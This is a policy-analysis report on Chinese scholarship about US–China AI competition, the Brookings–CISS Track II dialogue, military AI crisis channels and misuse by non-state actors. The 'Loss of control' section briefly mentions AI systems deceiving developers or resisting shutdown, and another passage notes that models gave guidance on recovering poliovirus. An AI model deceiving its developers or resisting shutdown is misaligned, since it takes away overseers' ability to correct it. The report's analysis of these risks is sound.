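In *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), Qi (2025) tried to explain why countries cooperate on some uses of AI and compete over others. The paper appeared in *国际政治研究*, a different Peking University journal, so it is not a publication of the institute.

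He sorts uses of AI by two properties of their risks: level, which is how much harm a risk could do, and identifiability, which is how likely people are to detect it. He deliberately leaves probability out of level because it would overlap with identifiability. A coding error that shows up in testing is easy to identify, while a slow effect on society or an unexpected interaction between two complex systems is hard to identify.

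Qi reasons that countries tend to cooperate over identifiable risks, because these give them a shared danger or a basis for trust, while hidden risks make them suspicious of each other. The level of risk affects how far they cooperate or become estranged.

| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to identify** | Regulation and control: countries cooperate to prevent harm, even without trust. Cases: AI and nuclear weapons; data transfers between the EU and Japan | Joint development: countries cooperate for gain. Cases: Chinese–German digital factories; AI in farming |
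| **Harder to identify** | Race and confrontation: each side fears the other's advantage. Cases: AI-driven cyber operations; lethal autonomous weapons | Cautious separation: countries keep contact limited. Cases: AI's electricity use; entertainment |

Countries may also disagree about how serious a risk is. Qi writes that China and the EU worry more about data security than the United States does, citing the 2020 EU court ruling that struck down a transatlantic data agreement. If better testing reveals a hidden risk, two countries may shift from racing each other to controlling the risk together.

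AI in nuclear early warning is hard to place in this scheme. Such software might combine satellite data to estimate for a president how likely it is that missiles are on the way. Qi puts nuclear weapons under regulation and control, and he has good evidence for this, since Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But he also says that AI in command and decision-making tends to be hard to identify as a risk, which would put the same software under race and confrontation.

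"Identifiable" is ambiguous because it can describe either the harm or how it would come about. Everyone can identify the possible harm, a nuclear war started by mistake, but hardly anyone can identify in advance how the software would fail or how a frightened president would interpret its output. The 2024 agreement covers the obvious danger of a machine launching nuclear weapons, but it doesn't specifically cover software that advises the person who launches them. The scheme therefore works better if early warning is split into these two risks than if it has to fit a single category.

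Qi also chose cases because they were typical of each category, so they illustrate the theory but hardly test it. He gives no scale for measuring either property, so analysts may be tempted to call a risk identifiable because countries already cooperate on it.

### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

In the same issue, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), argue against the analogy between AI and nuclear technology, which many people in this field take for granted. They criticize, among others, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants to restrict the spread of the most capable AI much as governments restrict nuclear technology, and Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who drew on nuclear arms control for ways to prevent an AI arms race. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called in 2023 for an AI agency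 similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Su and Jia's main objection is that nuclear weapons and AI spread differently. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, visible facilities, while AI grows through open research and shared code, and its value comes from use in many fields. The risks also differ. Inspectors know what a hidden bomb programme would look like, even if they don't know where it is, but AI regulators and developers may not know what the danger is.

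They also reject the comparison with the Cold War, partly citing two articles from the institute's Review. China and the United States trade heavily, and other countries matter more than they did during the Cold War. Talk of a new nuclear race could help start one, since countries might rush to develop AI before a treaty excluded latecomers. They add that American hawks deliberately use the analogy to win support for a harder line on China.

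Su and Jia are persuasive about models that anyone can download, because no inspector can take those back. Their case is weaker for the most advanced systems, because training these takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make and which fill large buildings. Su and Jia themselves say that regulators should control the important components that let AI spread, rather than its final uses. That is close to how nuclear controls work, with chips in place of uranium.

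Qi also borrows from the Cold War, since he wants a hotline like the one between Washington and Moscow, but their objection does little to weaken his case either. A hotline is useful because crises are quick and confusing, which is true whether or not AI is as easy to contain as plutonium.

### A narrower channel

Qi (2026) developed the hotline idea in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, published on China-US Focus in June 2026. The article describes AI's effects at three levels. At the tactical level, AI speeds up individual weapons and units, and this is where China and the United States compete most directly. At the operational level, it combines information from forces across a whole region, so an isolated incident can grow faster than commanders can control. At the strategic level, it may threaten the ability to retaliate, which gives both governments a reason to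 cooperate.

Much of this repeats the earlier article, but Qi is now blunter about motives. In the usual "security dilemma", two countries that only want to be safe frighten each other into arming. Qi thinks the present contest is worse, because both sides also want to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. He fears that they will "win the race but lose security."

His proposal is more precise than anything he suggested in the Review. Officials would use the channel only to find out whether a dangerous AI fault was real or faked and whether it was spreading, not to settle a crisis or assign blame. They would tell each other when the fault happened, which sector it affected, how confident they were about the cause, any signs of deception, and what they had done to contain it.

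In the encounter at sea, the Chinese navy could report that it had lost contact with one drone at a certain time and that its others were responding normally. The message would probably arrive too late to save the drone, but it might prevent the second shot.

Admitting a fault reveals to a rival where your systems are weak, and the rival may think you are lying. The rival may also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A channel limited to technical facts might be easier to use than a call between ministers, because nobody has to apologise or accept blame, but Qi gives no example of one working between the Chinese and American armed forces.

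### The seminar of July 2025

On 4 July 2025 the institute devoted a session of the North Pavilion Salon to the subject. Qin (2025) reported in *IISS, PKU Holds Seminar on “Great Power Strategic Stability in the Digital Age”* that experts came from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Renmin University, China Foreign Affairs University and elsewhere. Yang Nan of the Academy chaired the session, and the institute's executive vice president, Guan Guihai, gave a speech. The topics included nuclear strategy, public accusations over cyberattacks, the role of intelligence, and governing the risks of military AI from design to retirement.

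The participants concluded that the traditional theory of strategic stability still explains a good deal, but that widespread use of AI will probably change the conditions for stability. They wanted a balance between innovation and stability, but the published account doesn't say where they disagreed or how much of one they would give up for the other. On 23 September, participants at another salon discussed AI, semiconductors, aerospace, biomanufacturing and critical minerals as fields of competition with the United States.

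### Loss of control

These scholars write very little about the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI altogether. In his Review article, Qi doubts whether human-level general AI will ever exist. In 2025 he lists earlier research on loss of control but builds his theory mostly around other dangers. When he writes about loss of control in 2026, he means military systems that start or escalate a conflict. Su and Jia, who are not at the institute, advise experts not to let superintelligence or doomsday scenarios take over the discussion.

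None of these three articles by Qi examines how an AI system might deceive its developers or resist being switched off, or how terrorists might use one to make a biological weapon. The journal's contents lists show no article on these subjects either. The most likely reason is that the authors are international relations specialists, who mostly study AI as something governments use against each other.

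Qi's theory could cover loss of control over an advanced AI system. This risk would be severe and hard to identify, so he would expect countries to race rather than cooperate. His theory implies that if researchers found reliable ways to detect it, rivals would become more willing to control the risk together, even without trusting each other more.

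## Unofficial US–China talks on AI and the institute's part in them

Qi's channel would need cooperation from the US and Chinese governments, which have rarely discussed AI with each other. Their officials held one formal meeting devoted to it between October 2019 and June 2026. In the same period, scholars and former officials from the two countries met 14 times in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and CISS at Tsinghua University. Qi takes part in that dialogue, but his institute does not run it.

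### How a Track II dialogue works

Diplomats call such unofficial talks Track II. (Official talks are Track I, and Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and experts.) Usually a think tank in each country chooses a delegation, a foundation pays, and the delegations meet in private. They cannot commit their governments to anything.

Unofficial talks are attractive because participants can raise ideas without committing their governments. If a serving American official suggested limits on using AI to hunt submarines, Beijing might take it as an offer and Congress as a concession. A professor can suggest the same thing to see how the other side reacts. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability".

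The participants then have to get their ideas to officials, which they do by briefing former colleagues, publishing papers or going back into government. Edelman argues that officials need this help because they have no time for 100 hours of talks or a 50-page study on every question. Chinese think tanks often have a more direct route. CISS does commissioned research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The drawback is that Americans in the talks can't always tell a scholar's opinion from a ministry's.

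### The Brookings–CISS dialogue

In July 2019, after a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, a security conference at Tsinghua, Brookings asked Fu Ying, the head of CISS, whether Brookings and CISS could hold a US–China dialogue. The first round followed in October. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, gave this account in January 2025 at the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

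Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, explained the reasoning behind them at the same event. By 2018 people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race, partly because the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players. Meserole's group feared that each country would build up its military AI because it saw the other doing so and had no way to ask why. The group began with two countries because nuclear norms had also started between two rivals and then spread.

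The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest founded, funded the talks. The teams met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, and went online during the pandemic. For the first few years they published nothing about the talks. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, later took over the American team. CISS draws on a pool of 20 to 30 Chinese experts, not all of whom attend every round.

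Early on, the teams exchanged memos on how military AI can fail. Meserole thought this exchange was among the most useful things they did. If American officers believe that China doesn't understand the dangers, they can argue for taking less care over safety themselves, and a Chinese memo listing the dangers weakens that argument.

The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which a military AI system made a mistake, and deliberately did not specify whose system it was. In later games, Chinese and American participants played on the same team to study how an AI error in a conventional war might escalate. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios so that each could see what the other feared most.

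Their main public product is a pair of glossaries. In February 2024 the teams discussed the first six terms in Munich, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", and they published the results that August. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that each team built its own list so that the other could tell exactly what it meant. The teams did not try to agree on common definitions. By June 2026 they had produced three reports on terminology.

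American and Chinese definitions of the same term can differ widely. The Pentagon considers a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. China's 2018 position paper for the UN arms talks listed further features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A ban based on the Chinese definition would not cover most weapons that fit the American one.

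The participants also disagreed about artificial general intelligence. Ryan Hass of Brookings observed that the Chinese participants were more doubtful that it would come soon, or at all. Dong Ting of CISS attributed this partly to Chinese philosophical tradition, which treats wisdom as something people keep accumulating from experience and never complete. Dong also pointed to Chinese companies' focus on practical applications. This second reason is more convincing, because the companies' interests seem to have shifted since then, while the philosophy presumably has not. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, two leading Chinese AI companies, were discussing general intelligence in public.

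### A military crisis in four phases

Some of the most detailed joint work concerns crises that military AI might cause. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides such a crisis into four phases, and one American and two Chinese participants respond. The example here is invented:

1. **Initiation.** Something goes wrong with an AI system, or a government uses one in a dangerous way. An American cyber-defence program mistakes traffic from a Chinese power company for an attack.
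2. **Action.** The system does something that the other country can observe. The program disables the company's computers.
3. **Effect.** People, infrastructure, armed forces or the environment suffer harm. A Chinese city loses electricity, and patients die in its hospitals.
4. **Response.** The injured country repairs the damage, fights back or retaliates. If the Chinese military retaliates with AI tools of its own, those can fail too, and the cycle starts again.

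Governments can try to prevent the first phase or limit the damage in the last. Either way they have to decide which dangers to tackle first, and Sisson admits that there is no good way to do this. The usual method multiplies the probability of an event by its seriousness, but nobody can estimate the probability. If a crisis scores 1,000 for seriousness and its probability is anywhere between one in a thousand and one in ten, its risk score is between 1 and 100, so it could belong at the top or the bottom of the list. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the systems closest to use. Sun Chenghao of CISS prefers the second option, while keeping watch on newer systems.

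One of the possible measures Kahl lists is a pledge that a person must authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as when one warship shadows another. This would rule out the worst case, a machine that opens fire by itself, and neither navy would lose much by promising it. But the American captain in the encounter at sea would not have broken this pledge by shooting down the drone. Sun sees the problem and writes that the person "in the loop" often gives only formal approval.

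On the Chinese side, Sun proposes that crisis channels include technical means of telling a real malfunction from a deliberate attack. This would help answer the question that the Chinese and American captains could not. But to prove that a drone's software had failed, the Chinese navy might have to hand over data that also showed how to defeat the drone. Kahl warns that the openness needed for trust can create such weaknesses, and that an observer usually can't tell a drone with AI from one without. Sun's proposal would do more good than Kahl's pledge, but it is much harder to carry out.

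### How the institute is connected

There is no evidence that Peking University's institute has convened, paid for or hosted any round of this dialogue. Brookings and CISS name each other as the conveners and do not mention the institute.

The institute is connected to the channel through individuals, mainly Qi Haotian. Brookings describes him as a member of the Chinese delegation, and CISS includes him in its AI project team. His June 2026 article on the channel is also a chapter in the report by Xiao and colleagues. That report lists him as an associate professor at Peking University's School of International Studies and deputy head of its security studies department, but does not mention his fellowship at the institute.

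The teams' joint papers name only some of the other Chinese participants. Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao, Dong Ting and the doctoral researcher Zheng Lefeng are at CISS. Lu Chuanying, who has played in the war games, was at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies in early 2025 and is now at Tongji University. Li Chen and Zhao Minghao, the two fellows who also have posts at CISS, are not named as authors or speakers in this work. Qi most likely attends because he knows about military AI, and he would probably attend even if the institute did not exist.

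### Qi on misuse by terrorists and criminals

In February 2026 CISS and Brookings met in Munich and discussed how terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors might misuse AI. In March CISS published a Chinese-language report on the same subject, titled in English *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026). Qi wrote one of its six chapters, which covers biological weapons and terrorism, subjects his articles on military AI leave out.

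The chapter began as a reply in English to Kyle Chan of Brookings. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* proposed that the United States and China agree on common safety rules for AI models, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up a hotline. Common rules would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a terrorist refused by an American model tries a Chinese one.

Qi agrees with most of this but analyses the danger differently. He names five sources of risk: how much AI adds to a person's skills, how fast and widely it spreads harm, how hard it is to trace the culprit, how it combines with fields such as biology, and how weak the police and regulators are. He argues that the real danger comes from combinations of these. For example, an AI tool for designing organisms is most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised, materials cross borders easily and practical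 know-how circulates online. He thinks governments should worry about this "contextual risk" as well as what a model can do.

This point is useful because a government can inspect laboratories even when it can't control a model that anyone may download. But the two kinds of risk are less separate than Qi suggests. In the same CISS report, Xiao Qian describes a RAND study in which three AI models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. As models supply more of the expertise that Qi's example requires, lacking it stops being a barrier.

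He sets three conditions for cooperation. It should deal with specific problems rather than political values. It should grow in small steps, beginning with parallel safeguards on how AI models answer chemical and biological questions, limited exchanges between regulators, and joint scenario exercises in Track II talks. It must not hold back development, so he opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities and wants help for poorer countries that lack regulators.

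The last condition suits China, which is a target of export controls and a leading source of open models, but it is not simply the Chinese position, since two of Qi's colleagues in the Chinese delegation are less permissive. Writing about terrorists in the same report, Sun Chenghao wants to bring highly capable models under multilateral export controls, and even gives American controls some credit for keeping such models from unidentified users. Xiao Qian wants to restrict the release of models with proven weapons-related abilities.

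### The institute's own channels

The institute's foreign contacts mostly concern subjects other than AI. In 2022, when the pandemic had stopped nearly all academic travel, Wang Jisi went to the United States, and Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington went to China. In April 2023 they published *Breaking the Ice*, a report that urged both governments to make it easier for scholars to visit each other. Track II dialogues depend on such visits, but the report was not about AI.

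The North Pavilion Dialogue is the institute's closest equivalent to Track II talks, but it is a general conference on world politics. The Brookings–CISS teams discuss the same AI questions over successive rounds.

AI came up more directly in May 2023, when the Council of Councils, an international network of think tanks led by the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, held a session on governing it. The meeting involved many countries, so it was not a bilateral channel between the US and China.

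### Do governments listen?

Qi writes that the Track II talks on military AI have had "tangible policy impact", but he gives no example. The best candidate is the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. Brookings had reported that spring that both teams in the talks favoured such control. Kahl said in January 2025 that he was proud the presidents had endorsed a principle that participants in the dialogue had agreed on. Forrest, who helped to pay for the talks, credited the glossary.

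The order of events fits their account, but there is a simpler explanation for why the United States agreed. The Pentagon had made human control of nuclear decisions its policy in 2022, when Kahl ran its policy office, so he may have carried the idea from the government into Track II rather than the reverse. The unofficial talks may have helped persuade China by reassuring its officials that the wording was not a trap, but American diplomats had also publicly asked China for such a commitment in May 2024. Zheng, a member of the Chinese delegation, calls the result "largely symbolic".

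The official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 is even weaker evidence. Brookings had hoped that its quiet work would give the governments the confidence to talk directly, and they did talk. But Hass calls the meeting "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve. Nearly five years of Track II talks had not prevented this. The governments held no second meeting under Biden.

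In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume official talks. The dialogue's members had been recommending this, but the leaders had other reasons for agreeing. Hass thought the most pressing issue was AI's ability to strengthen cyberattacks and threaten critical infrastructure, and both governments could recognize that danger without advice from a think tank.

Hass has met doubts about Track II talks inside and outside government, and the sceptics have a good case. The participants have no power, the evidence for their influence comes mostly from themselves and a donor, and relations between the governments can undo their work. Xiao Qian admitted in 2025 that political tension had limited the talks' progress and that new sanctions made meetings harder. Qi's advice to "break through bureaucratic barriers" and get the findings into military decisions suggests that many findings have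 not reached those decisions.

Edelman replies that Track II should offer better ideas rather than better access, and that governments remain free to ignore those ideas. Hass adds that progress is "jagged", with fruitless meetings followed by sudden advances. This is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because any fruitless meeting might precede an advance. An official text that used the glossary's definitions, or a serving official who credited the talks, would be much better evidence of their influence. The dialogue plausibly made official talks easier by training people who know the subject and each other, but it has not yet been shown to have caused any decision.

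Events since the summer suggest that the governments choose their own agenda. Economic officials were the first to take up the subject. They discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and on a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The unofficial teams had spent much of their time on military AI, but trade and finance officials would not be the ones to handle a military incident such as one involving a drone.

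The incident channel resembles what Chan, Qi and Xiao Qian had proposed, but hotlines are an old idea, and the governments could easily have thought of one without Track II. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. The next talks were still due on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Qi's June article could help, since it lists what a first message should contain.
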